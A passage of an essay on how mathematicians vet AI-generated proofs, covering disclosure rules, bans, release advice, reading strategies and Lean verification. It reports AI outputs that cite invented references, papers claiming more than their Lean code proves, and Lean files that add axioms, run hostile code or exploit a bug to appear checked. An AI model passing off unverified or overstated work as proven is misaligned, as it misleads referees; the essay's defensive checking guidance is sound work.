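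Disclosure rules are easy to introduce, but gatekeepers cannot reliably verify what authors declare. Many authors do comply, and a quarter of the mathematics papers posted on arXiv in August acknowledged AI use. A referee who sees this acknowledgement knows to check the short passages closely and open the cited works.

Disclosure works only if authors can admit to using AI without hurting their careers. Weinreich wants mathematics departments to give more weight in promotion decisions to papers written without AI. Authors who used a model would then be at a disadvantage if they admitted it, so they would have a reason to hide it.

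Authors who are personally responsible for their papers cannot blame the chatbot for an error, but somebody has to find the error first. Sang-il Oum, a mathematician at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, told the Korean news site inews24 (Jeong, 2026) that more and more papers come from people outside mathematics who have used a model to find a counterexample to a small problem. Oum said that these authors often do not understand the content and that the papers are very awkward to read. Such authors can accept responsibility in good faith, but they may not recognize a mistake even when a referee points it out.

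Weinreich proposes that journals test for understanding directly. Any mathematician who showed that they understood a paper as well as an author should could claim co-ownership of it, even after publication, and some papers might have hundreds of owners. A person who cannot follow the proof they submitted would fail this test. Weinreich admits that it would take an immense amount of time, because explaining one paper in full to a sceptical audience can take an entire graduate course. That makes it unsuitable for screening incoming proofs, although Terence Tao's demand for a clear expert-level talk is a quicker version of the same idea.

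### Banning machine-written work

SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, stopped taking most papers about AI in November 2025. Like the Paris Academy's rule on squaring the circle, the ban let moderators reject a paper because of its subject. But it lasted only about three months, allowed appeals for empirical social science, and exempted work that a peer-reviewed journal had already accepted.

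The pause relieved the moderators and gave a committee time to write a permanent policy, according to the server's director, Philip Cohen, in *SocArXiv releases AI policy* (2026). The March 2026 policy is meant to reduce the volume of machine-written text without moderators spending too much time on each paper. Cohen's team relies on human judgement rather than automated detection. This avoids the contest between detectors and users that Sigurðsson describes, but moderators have to look at every paper themselves, and Cohen does not promise perfectly uniform decisions. Another server, aiXiv, accepts machine-written papers.

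As of late 2025, MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, banned machine-written mathematics. Under its policy, *What is this site's policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence tools?*, moderators will probably delete a post if they judge that AI produced its mathematics, and the author loses any reputation points the post earned. Repeat offenders risk suspension. Users may have a model translate or polish their writing if they say so.

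These moderators can act on much weaker evidence than arXiv requires. A mistake also does less damage, since a wrongly accused user loses one answer rather than a year of postings. Still, no one can tell for certain whether an argument was written by a machine or by a person with a bland style.

One of MathOverflow's reasons for its ban is weaker now. The policy described AI as unable to answer research-level questions consistently, but by October the best system in First Proof solved nine problems out of ten. Another reason still holds, which is that people who post a question could have asked a chatbot themselves and want to hear from an expert. The same ban would make less sense on Thomas Bloom's Erdős site, where visitors mainly want to know whether a problem is solved, and it would have kept out Liam Price's proof of Problem 1196.

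The Lean community filters proofs mainly by how they are written. Its shared library, mathlib, has conventions that let others reuse each result. Boldt (2026) points out in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* that models' formal proofs often do not follow these conventions. People still do almost all the work of adapting these proofs, so a correct one can wait a long time to enter the library.

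### The case for refusing AI mathematics

Weinreich wants the whole profession to refuse AI. In Weinreich's view, the purpose of a paper is to certify that a mathematician has practised the art and come to understand something completely. Mathematicians develop much of that understanding while they write. If a model writes the paper, the result may be true, but the paper is no longer evidence of what its author understands.

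Weinreich also doubts that people will agree to check machine-written papers by the thousand, because the work is boring. Weinreich expects them to hand the refereeing to machines too and end up only passing messages between machines. Weinreich compares them to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The novice is sure of a win and a loss, or two draws, but has not really played either game.

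Weinreich argues that none of this is inevitable, because mathematicians govern their own profession and decide what earns credit. Departments could reserve some posts for people who avoid AI. About 150 mathematicians wrote to Weinreich after an early version of the essay circulated, and the exchange led to the Association for Human Mathematics, which had about 700 members by late September.

The Korean social scientist Park Han-woo told Jeong that concern about AI is no reason to exclude it from scholarship. Park would accept AI's contribution if a researcher can explain, verify and answer for it. This is a reasonable reply for authors who can do those things, but it does not help with the papers that Oum describes.

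A ban is hard for an editor to enforce, and when it works it can exclude valuable results. It would have kept the Jacobian counterexample out of the journals, even though a reader can check it by hand. Weinreich, who has argued that solutions matter less to mathematicians than the activity of solving problems, might accept that loss. But people would still need to know that the conjecture is false, and they would have to learn it from a post on X. A ban would also do little to restrain AI companies, which, as Weinreich acknowledges, can publish their results themselves.

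### What AI companies and authors should supply

Other mathematicians would accept machine-written results if more evidence came with them. Demands on the companies grew after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields medallists published a statement they had prepared within a week. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) regretted that there had been no time for wider consultation.

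The signatories object to companies treating open problems as benchmarks. They say the purpose of solving problems is "conceptual understanding and insight" (Howlett, *25 winners of math's ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*). According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026), they also argue that some announcements are too hasty to leave time to write a proper paper, bring out the new ideas or cite earlier work. The statement sets no rules for submission, but missing explanations and citations are a large part of what makes machine-written proofs slow to read for the people who must check them.

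More than 7,000 people had signed by 18 September. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, published his reasons for not signing. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the objections would look worse with time. He argued that ideas of a valid proof have changed before, and that no one person can fully absorb the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages. His point about understanding is fair, but mathematicians took decades over that proof and do not have decades for each new batch of results.

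OpenAI meanwhile had a large batch of results to release. It reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a model it had begun training on 28 August had already resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company had approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board, but they decided to form an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine unpaid members include Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. Another member, Hairer, wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that only members take part in the group's discussions and that they have signed nothing restricting what they say in public, apart from the usual confidentiality.

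The group consulted mathematicians, received more than 600 replies and published its advice on 29 September as *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The group recommends that a mathematician who fully understands a result post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. If nobody understands the result yet, the company should first have its models search the literature for related ideas and rewrite the proof as a conventional paper. It should then deposit the paper in a repository that no AI company controls and that records every change.

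Boldt had already proposed stricter requirements for individual authors in August. The Leiden group, AGMAI and Boldt agree on the general direction but differ a good deal in what they ask for.

| | Leiden Declaration | AGMAI | Boldt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should supply it | Mathematicians in general | AI companies whose results nobody yet understands | Anyone reporting a result from a language model |
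| Model and tools | Tools and computing resources | Model, running time and estimated cost | Exact version of the model and any harness |
| Prompts | No specific request | Yes | Yes |
| Formal proof | Where feasible and appropriate | As far as possible, with its status made clear | Yes |
| Human explanation | A possible requirement for organizations to set | Company helps to fund it | Yes, from the author |
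| Unsuccessful attempts | No specific request | Number of comparable problems that the models failed to solve | No specific request |

Only AGMAI asks about failures, which may be the most useful information for estimating the odds that a proof is correct. It would be worth asking the same question of an amateur who sends in a single proof, although nobody could check the answer.

Prompts are useful too, because a referee who knows that the author demanded a complete proof has a reason to look for invented theorems. Boldt praises OpenAI for publishing the full two-page prompt for its July proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem about networks, but criticizes it for not saying which version of the model it used. Models do not give the same answer every time, and Boldt compares this to chemistry, where researchers describe an experiment in detail so that others can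 repeat it several times and compare the results.

OpenAI's October release, which came a week after AGMAI's advice, met only some of these requests. It gave the number of problems OpenAI had tried, but fewer than half of the results had complete Lean proofs, and only ten problems came with the summary of the model's reasoning that the group wanted for every result. AGMAI can only advise the companies, which make the decisions.

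Matteo Capucci (2026) welcomed the group's advice in a post on Mastodon, especially the point that companies would do more for mathematics by giving all mathematicians equal access to the best models. Wider access would let more people examine how a model reached its result, but it would probably also increase the number of papers to check.

### Fairness to outsiders

Boldt expects authors to complain that nobody asks other mathematicians for prompts and formal proofs. Boldt replies that these authors have done much less work than other mathematicians and should carry a heavier burden of proof, partly to protect referees from a flood of poor papers. This is fair to someone who produced a paper in an afternoon, but harder on people like Wouter van Doorn, who rework a model's proof until others can read it and so have already done much of what a referee needs.

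Amateurs have a better case against rules that depend on an author's standing. Some have obtained correct solutions with language models, but they are likely to lack a personal endorsement or a record of journal papers. The Leiden group welcomes newcomers and asks mathematicians to make their standards explicit and give outsiders a way to take part. Cohen wants SocArXiv to help independent researchers who would meet scholarly standards if somebody explained them.

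arXiv offers much less help. Its moderators do not give feedback, and in some cases it will consider an appeal only after a conventional journal has accepted the paper. An amateur whose paper arXiv rejects may never learn whether the trouble was the mathematics, the format or the subject. The policy is understandable, since arXiv has few staff and Jean d'Alembert's six reports to the same monk show where explanations can lead. But a short standard reason would cost little and might prevent a second bad submission, which would also take up a moderator's time.

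Requiring evidence is fairer than requiring connections, because an unknown author can in principle provide it. Amateurs don't need a professor's introduction to submit a formal proof, and they can use a model to help write one, although the strongest models and long runs cost more than some people can pay. They would find Boldt's demand for a human explanation much harder to meet, because they would have to understand the argument. Gatekeepers might reasonably ask unknown authors for a formal proof when they claim a famous result, and accept a well-explained argument in prose from someone who can answer questions about it.

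### A separate place for unchecked proofs

Marco Trombetti, a mathematician at the University of Naples, thinks machine-written proofs need their own venue. In *ProofForum* (2026) he describes a website he built with a few friends and colleagues, where people can post such proofs before anyone has checked them. Other users can then report gaps, suggest repairs, point out that a result is already known or vouch for the argument. The site would record who generated a proof, who verified it and who made it readable, so that checkers get credit too.

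Trombetti also hopes to avoid waste. Several researchers may ask a model to solve the same problem, pay for hundreds of attempts and get much the same argument. A public record would show them what others have tried and where it failed. A registry called Palomar already exists for mathematics that Lean has verified, but Trombetti wants people to discuss a proof and understand why it works, which verification alone does not achieve.

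A journal that refuses unchecked machine-written papers could refer their authors to ProofForum, as SocArXiv refers authors to aiXiv. Richardson observes that in fields such as computer science, just having a paper on arXiv can bring status. A site for unchecked proofs cannot offer that, so some authors will not want to use it. Professionals could also come to ignore ProofForum, as many ignore viXra, if false proofs greatly outnumber true ones and nobody marks which are which.

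Trombetti has tested the idea by posting several machine-written papers without having checked every detail. The papers claim to solve problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known collection of open questions in group theory. If no group theorist reads them, they will remain unchecked, like papers left in a professor's inbox. But if one finds a mistake, a single comment can save everyone else from having to look for it.

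## Reading a claimed solution

Page 1 is a poor place to start reading one of Trombetti's unchecked papers, or a proof that has arrived by email, because the early pages of machine-written papers are often routine and sound. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that in May, three months after First Proof's first challenge, it was still unclear whether some of the answers were correct.

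An expert can avoid a lot of reading by starting with the questions that are quickest to answer and stopping once one rules the paper out. The expert can begin with the problem's exact statement and history, since checking these doesn't require reading the proof. This approach also works on polished text, unlike the older checklists, which relied partly on typesetting and tone.

### Before reading the proof

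The reader should compare the original problem with the theorem that the paper proves, which may differ from the one in the abstract, because small differences in wording can matter. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) describes a problem that asks whether one can always find infinitely many vectors of length 1 in an infinite-dimensional space that are all at least 1 + ε apart, for some fixed ε greater than zero and a particular measure of distance. Mathematicians already knew how to keep every pair more than 1 apart, so a paper that proved only this would repeat an old theorem. It would not solve the problem, because distances of 1.1, 1.01, 1.001 and so on all exceed 1 but not by any fixed margin.

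If the two statements differ, the reader can stop and tell the author which problem the paper addresses. If the original wording makes the problem absurdly easy, the error may be in the list where it was published, and the list's maintainer will want to know.

The next step is to search for an earlier solution, because a problem's being listed as open is weak evidence that it is open. Feng and colleagues quote a description of Bloom's site in which "open" roughly means that at least one professional searched the internet for a solution and found none. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems that the site listed as open.

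Lists also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI (2026) built a benchmark from 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, and 17 have since been solved. Every model it had tested by 29 October had training data that ended before the first of those solutions appeared. A model relying on that data alone would therefore wrongly classify all 17 as open.

Searching for an earlier solution was part of the slowest step in the Aletheia project, so it makes sense to split the search in two. Half an hour at the start will catch the easy cases, and a thorough search can wait until a checker has read some of the argument without finding a serious error. If an earlier solution turns up, the new proof may still be correct, but nobody needs to check it urgently.

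### The step that carries the difficulty

Most of a long proof is usually routine, so the reader needs to find the place where the paper does something that earlier attempts could not. One way is to work backwards from the final theorem and ask whether a specialist would believe each lemma at once. The lemma a specialist would doubt is the one to read first, even if the paper gives it only three lines.

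Sometimes there is no such lemma. In *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof*, posted in July 2025, Sweeney (2025) asked users of the Lean community's forum about a short formal proof of the conjecture. Michael Rothgang replied that the accompanying description looked machine-written and that a proof of only 140 lines felt impossible. The proof's length was a good reason to expect an error, but it didn't refute the proof, since the Jacobian counterexample is also short.

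Once the reader has found the hard step, a narrow question may be enough to test it. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) began as a draft by ChatGPT. Part of the argument needed an injection, a rule that never gives two different inputs the same output, to show that one collection is no larger than another. ChatGPT's rule was not an injection. A reader who saw how much depended on the rule could have skipped the rest and looked for two inputs with the same output. If the hard step fails and has no standard repair, the reader can stop checking.

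If the reader finds no error in the step, they should open the works it cites and check that the cited theorem exists, that its conditions hold here and that its conclusion is strong enough. The reader can check other references later. For example, a Google DeepMind model other than Aletheia answered a stronger version of Problem 75, and one invented reference appeared only in a side remark that the proof never used. That reference was a reason to trust the text less, but it did not make the argument wrong.

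If the cited theorem is missing, the reader can stop and ask the author to prove it. A step that relies on several results the reader cannot check is also hard to accept. Rute (2025), writing about formal proofs on the Lean forum, estimated that each axiom (a statement assumed without proof) makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Unchecked citations probably have a similar effect on a proof in prose.

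### Arguments that prove too much

A reader can sometimes show that an argument is wrong without finding the faulty line, by checking whether the same argument would prove a similar statement that is false. If it would, the argument is wrong and the reader can stop checking.

One of Acuaviva and Acuaviva's theorems is an example of how to choose the false statement. The theorem is about operators (maps between infinite-dimensional spaces) and assumes that the target space is separable, meaning that some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point. Without that assumption the theorem is false, and Aleksander Pełczyński had already given a counterexample. Any correct proof must therefore use separability somewhere, and a referee can look for the step that uses it.

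The Collatz conjecture is a simpler example. It states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 7, the sequence is 7, 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The problem was still open in late November 2026, when *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture* (Evans, 2026) used it as an example of something easy to state and hard to prove.

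Many attempted proofs rely on an average. If n is odd, 3n + 1 is even, so at least one halving follows. Exactly one halving follows for half of all odd numbers, exactly two for a quarter, exactly three for an eighth, and so on. The average number of halvings is therefore

1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + … = 2.

So each odd number is multiplied by 3 and, on average, halved twice before the next odd number appears. For large numbers the added 1 hardly matters, so the typical factor (a geometric average, which suits repeated multiplication) is 3/4. The attempted proof ends with the claim that a sequence that keeps shrinking like this cannot grow for ever or enter a loop, and so must fall to 1.

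The calculation of the average is correct. Changing the rule for odd numbers from 3n + 1 to 3n − 1 tests the conclusion. Under the new rule, 1, 5, 9 and 13 lead to 2, 14, 26 and 38, which can each be halved only once, while 3, 7, 11 and 15 lead to 8, 20, 32 and 44, which can each be halved at least twice. The proportions are again a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, so the average number of halvings is still 2 and the typical factor is still 3/4. If the argument were valid, every sequence under the new rule would also fall to 1. But the sequence starting from 5 runs 5, 14, 7, 20, 10, 5 and repeats forever without reaching 1.

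The loop also shows what went wrong. Its only odd numbers are 5 and 7. There is one halving after the 5 and two after the 7, so three in total, while the average predicts four. The average is over all odd numbers, and those in a single sequence need not be a fair sample. A proof of the conjecture has to cover every sequence, including the least typical.

If an author objects that 3n − 1 is irrelevant to a paper about 3n + 1, the reader can ask which line of the proof becomes false when the sign changes. A correct proof must have such a line, because the rule 3n − 1 is the Collatz rule applied to negative numbers with the minus signs left out. Starting from −5, the Collatz rule gives −14, −7, −20, −10 and then −5 again, so a correct proof must use the fact that the starting number is positive. A proof that does use it may still be wrong for another reason.

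The average is still a good heuristic. Each odd number accounts for three steps on average, one multiplication and two halvings, which together reduce the natural logarithm of the number by ln(4/3). This suggests that n reaches 1 in about 3/ln(4/3) × ln n steps, or 10.43 × ln n. In September 2026 Lech Mazur released a Lean-checked proof that a positive proportion of starting numbers reach 1 within 10.46 × ln n steps. ProofAtlas, a website for formal mathematics written with AI agents, presents this result with a note that the full conjecture remains open. Mazur's theorem allows for exceptions, which the conjecture does not.

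### Known obstacles and a conversation

For some famous problems, mathematicians have proved that certain families of methods cannot work. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that if every program could get instant answers to a fixed collection of questions, P would equal NP for some collections and not for others. Many standard arguments about programs hold whichever collection is used, so they cannot settle P versus NP.

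In 1972 John Conway proved that no algorithm can decide, for every rule of the same general type as the Collatz rule and every starting number, whether the sequence reaches 1. His result rules out any paper that offers a method for deciding all such cases, but not one that relies on special features of 3n + 1.

Authors don't have to name these obstacles, but their proofs need a step that gets around them. A specialist who sees that there is no such step can stop reading. This check comes fairly late in the order because it takes someone who knows the field's failed attempts. It also applies only to proofs, so when a paper offers a counterexample, it is better to check the example directly.

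If a paper passes all these checks, the reader should talk to its author and ask them to explain the hardest step without a model's help. A ten-minute call is better for this than email, because a model can write an email reply. Good questions, such as what happens in the smallest case or where the proof uses a particular assumption, have short answers. The reader should let an author who is nervous or not fluent in the language use notes.

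If the author fails to answer, the reader would have to do all the work of defending the proof. That is a fair reason to stop and suggest that the author find a collaborator, though it does not make the proof false. If the author answers well, the reader can begin checking line by line or send the paper to a referee.

### Kevin Barreto and Liam Price

Kevin Barreto and Liam Price met in the summer of 2025 on a Discord server about AI, and in December they began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. According to Quanta Magazine, they noticed that the model made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier than they were. That wording may have helped the model, but it also left out a reason for caution.

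Their Christmas claim about Problem 333 failed because the answer was already known. The problem concerns a set A of whole numbers whose share of the numbers up to N shrinks towards zero as N grows. The question is whether there is always a set B such that every member of A is the sum of two members of B, and the number of members of B up to N becomes negligible compared with √N.

The answer follows from a theorem in *Bases for Sets of Integers* (Erdős and Newman, 1977), which shows that for most sets of n numbers up to N, B needs at least n/log N or √N/2 members, whichever is smaller. If n is about N^0.6, A contains a vanishing share of the numbers up to N, but n/log N is eventually larger than √N/2, so B needs at least √N/2 members. This is not negligible compared with √N. Joining such sets at larger and larger values of N gives a set A for which no suitable B exists.

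The paper came out before Erdős posed the question in the form Bloom listed, so searching for the problem's wording would probably have missed it. A searcher had to look for a theorem that implied the answer. KoishiChan, the user who corrected Barreto, was on Feng and colleagues' team, and Aletheia had found the paper earlier that month. Barreto admitted this was the second time he had made this kind of mistake.

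On 4 January 2026 he announced a proof of Problem 728. The problem is to find how large the gap a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where a! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to a. The wording on the website was vague and allowed trivial answers. If a = n, for example, the two products are identical and the gap is b, which has no upper limit.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) reports that after Barreto settled one reading of the problem, people on the forum agreed that the result was only partial and worked out what Erdős had probably meant. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could handle that version. By 6 January Aristotle, a system that writes proofs in Lean, had produced a formal proof that the gap can be about as large as any chosen multiple of log n, infinitely often, even when a and b both stay well below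 n.

KoishiChan then searched for an earlier solution and found none. This was some evidence that none existed, because KoishiChan had found older solutions to several other problems that AI had supposedly been first to solve. Forum members also wrote to Carl Pomerance, who had published related work in 2015. Pomerance replied on 11 January that a similar result should follow from his own methods, and then wrote a note proving it. Tao concluded that the machine-written proof was still the first to address the problem explicitly.

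The result held, though it was less novel than it first appeared. Lean had already checked the argument, and the experts supplied the right question and explained how the answer related to earlier work. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer, worked with ChatGPT to turn the formal proof into readable prose, then checked it by hand as carefully as if he were sending his own paper to a journal.

Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Price later obtained the proof of Problem 1196 from a single prompt. The proof's method surprised specialists, and Tao and Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford joined Price and Barreto as co-authors of the resulting paper. Price could not have judged the proof alone, but he posted it where experts on the problem would see it, and they had good reason to be interested.

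### Guidance and labels for Erdős problems

By February 2026 the Erdős site offered written guidance on making a machine-written proof more credible. Tao publicly recommended it just before First Proof's organisers released their own solutions, because he expected both trustworthy and dubious claims. He wrote that much of the advice applied beyond Erdős problems. He particularly recommended formal proofs in Lean, but warned that such a proof could be worthless if it used extra axioms or mistranslated the problem.

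Volunteers also label attempts. *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a website based on an idea by the mathematician Paata Ivanisvili, collects models' attempts at open problems and sorts them under nine labels.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unreviewed | Nobody in the community has reviewed the attempt |
| Flagged | Still unreviewed, but somebody thinks it deserves attention |
| Incorrect | It contains a mistake or invalid reasoning |
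| Technicality | It answers the literal wording but not the intended problem |
| Trivial | It follows at once from standard results or known remarks |
| Partial | It makes some real progress but is far from a full solution |
| Plausible | It looks promising but is incomplete or unverified |
| Accepted | Somebody has verified it and supplied a citation |
| Known | It reproduces an existing result or counterexample |

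Labels like these let the next reader begin where the last one stopped. Barreto's proof for Problem 333 would be labelled "known", and most of Aletheia's 50 valid answers to misread problems would be labelled "technicality". Separate labels are useful because an author whose proof is "known" has made a very different mistake from one whose proof is "incorrect".

"Plausible" is less helpful. It covers both proofs with a known gap and proofs that nobody has finished reading, which need different work. A reviewer could fix this by adding a sentence about which steps they checked and where they stopped. The site also marks a problem "solved" when a model has produced only a claimed solution. A disclaimer explains this, but a visitor could still easily misunderstand.

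### Replying to the author

A professor who has not read a paper should say so. "I don't have time to read this" is honest and gives the author nothing to dispute, whereas an author told "this is wrong" may ask where the error is. The professor can also suggest a public forum that accepts such work. MathOverflow does not, and its moderators would have to deal with the post.

When the reader has found an error, a good reply is a modern version of Edmund Landau's card. For the Collatz argument it might read: "Your proof uses only the average factor of 3/4. The same average holds for 3n − 1, where 5 leads back to 5. Which line of your proof fails for that rule? I have not checked the rest." The last sentence matters because some authors will take silence about the other pages as approval.

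How much feedback a reader owes depends on what they have agreed to do. Nobody owes a stranger a report on an unsolicited email. An editor who has accepted a paper for review owes the author a decision and a short reason. A referee who recommends rejection because of an error, or anyone who calls a proof wrong in public, should describe the error precisely enough for someone else to check.

The reader usually needs to raise only one specific objection. The author should answer it before the reader looks at anything else, ideally in a paragraph rather than a long, model-written new version of the paper. If the answer is good, the reader should promptly say so, as Tao did with Wouter van Doorn. If the answer only repeats the claim, the reader can stop corresponding without feeling guilty.

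### Correcting an error after acceptance

When people find an error in a result they have already accepted, the correction should appear wherever the claim did, since a reader who finds the old announcement may never see a separate note. Barreto admitted his mistake about Problem 333 on the Erdős site, where he had made the claim. In a journal or on a preprint server, the authors should say which statements are affected and tell anyone who has used them. If the main theorem no longer has a proof, they should withdraw the claim, even if they hope to repair the proof.

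The paper on matching integers to multiples is a good model. Its authors used Aristotle to formalize ChatGPT's draft and noticed the faulty rule only afterwards. This puzzled them, because Lean had accepted the formal proof. They translated that proof back into ordinary language and found that Aristotle had replaced the rule with one that worked. They put the new rule in the paper and explained what had happened.

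Repairing a proof can also change the theorem, so the reader has to compare the new theorem with the original problem again. The second DeepMind model's answer to the stronger version of Problem 75 contained an invalid step. Feng and colleagues repaired it by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute. The repaired proof is valid, but it proves less than the model claimed because the theorem now depends on that assumption.

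## Checking a claimed solution with a proof assistant

A proof assistant can establish a theorem even when the written proof contains a false step, as the paper on matching integers to multiples showed. It can also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. With some care, though, gatekeepers can use it to accept a proof that nobody has read, as mathematicians did with the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

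### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. This one has one of each:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k : Nat, n = k + k

theorem six_is_even : IsEven 6 := ⟨3, rfl⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number n as even if there is a natural number k with n = k + k. In the second line, the statement that 6 is even is between the colon and `:=`, and the proof comes after `:=`. The proof uses 3 as the value of k, and `rfl` tells Lean to calculate both sides of 6 = 3 + 3 and confirm that they agree. If the proof had used 2, Lean would have reported an error, because 2 + 2 is not 6.

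Longer proofs would be too tedious to write at this level, so people use commands called tactics, which tell Lean to try a standard method such as induction. Lean expands these into a complete chain of logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the kernel as the trusted component around which the rest of Lean is built. Nobody has to trust the language model that wrote the proof, because the kernel should reject any invalid step.

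Authors also rely on Mathlib, the shared library. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that it holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines. A new proof can cite any of those theorems without proving it again.

An unfinished proof can also compile, so compiling is not enough to show that a claimed solution is correct. Lean lets users write `sorry` where a proof should go, and it processes the file with a warning. Overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* uses `sorry` this way in a first attempt at proving that 2 = 2.

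### A false solution that Lean accepts

The most important thing for a gatekeeper to read is the formal statement. The twin prime conjecture says that for every number N there is a prime p greater than N for which p + 2 is also prime. With Mathlib loaded, somebody might claim to prove it like this:

```
theorem twin_primes :
    ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > N → (Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)) :=
  fun N => ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero N)⟩
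```

Here `∀` means "for every", `∧` means "and", and `→` means "if … then". The arrow is the mistake and should be `∧`. As written, the theorem requires only a number p such that, *if* p is greater than N, then p and p + 2 are prime. The proof uses p = 0. Zero is never greater than N, so p and p + 2 don't have to be prime.

Lean correctly accepts this proof because the statement is true, but the statement has nothing to do with twin primes. The proof adds no axioms and exploits no bug, so every other checker would accept it too. A reader who knows the notation can spot the arrow. Changing p + 2 to p + 1 also exposes the problem, because the same proof still works even though 2 and 3 are the only consecutive primes.

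A mistake in stating a theorem in Lean can also make a true theorem look false. Kevin Buzzard gives an example in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample, and an author could announce a checked disproof of a theorem that Wiles proved.

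Lean also gives every function a value for every input. For natural numbers, 3 − 5 is 0, and dividing by zero gives 0. In the forum discussion that Rute joined, someone claiming a proof of the Riemann hypothesis admitted that they had not fully understood how Lean handles restrictions on a function's inputs, and rebuilt the whole proof.

These statements are short enough to read in a minute, but others are not. Buzzard reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. In the company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the crucial definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since a wrong definition would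 often make the theorem false. That is decent evidence, but it would be worthless in the twin prime example, where the slip made the theorem easier to prove.

### Comparing the paper with the code

Even a correct formal statement may not be the result claimed in the abstract. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem at all. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never said that the file covered the conjecture, but someone who saw only that a Lean file existed could easily have assumed it did.

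The owners of the website Artificial Wasteland applied Buzzard's questions to their own 26 Lean files and described the results in *The Footprint Moved*. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

The written proof may also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. If the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem, such a mismatch does not cast doubt on the theorem. But the written proof may be an argument that nobody has checked, so a referee still has to read it before recommending publication.

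### Extra axioms and hostile code

Lean also lets authors add their own axioms, which it accepts without proof. A public project called *Riemann Hypothesis Formalization* derives the hypothesis from several, including one named `vacuum_energy_positivity`, which is based on an idea about physics. The project labels its proof conditional, but Lean would accept the same code without that label. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on and also reveals a leftover `sorry`. Ordinary Mathlib proofs need at most three standard axioms, so a reviewer should ask about any others.

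The third danger is that a Lean file is a program, which can run other code while it compiles. That code could in theory delete files, so Buzzard opens machine-written projects in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer. It could also tamper with Lean's memory or pass the kernel input that triggers a bug. In September 2026, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) showed Lean displaying a nonsensical proof as checked. The fault was in a function for cutting up text, outside the kernel, and Lean's developers have since patched it.

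The remedy is to export the finished proof as plain data, which cannot run code, and have separate programs check it. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the command `lake check`, which does this inside a sandbox. With the `--paranoid` option, it runs four additional kernels.

| Fault | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement differs from the problem | A person who knows Lean and the subject reads the statement and its definitions |
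| The paper claims more than the code proves | A reader compares the main theorem in each |
| An author swaps in an easier theorem | `comparator`, a tool that matches the proved theorem against a statement the gatekeeper supplies |
| Added axioms or an unfinished proof | `#print axioms` |
| Code that bypasses or corrupts the kernel | `lake check`, which rechecks an exported copy in a sandbox |
| A bug in the kernel itself | Several up-to-date kernels, run with `lake check --paranoid` |

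In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tested some of these defences on six deliberately misleading files, five of which seemed to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Checking the axioms caught two, and rechecking the proof caught one that had skipped the kernel. The other three passed every automatic test and were caught only by reading the definitions. The sample is tiny and Sonny built it to make a point, but it suggests that gatekeepers should spend their limited time reading definitions.

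### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

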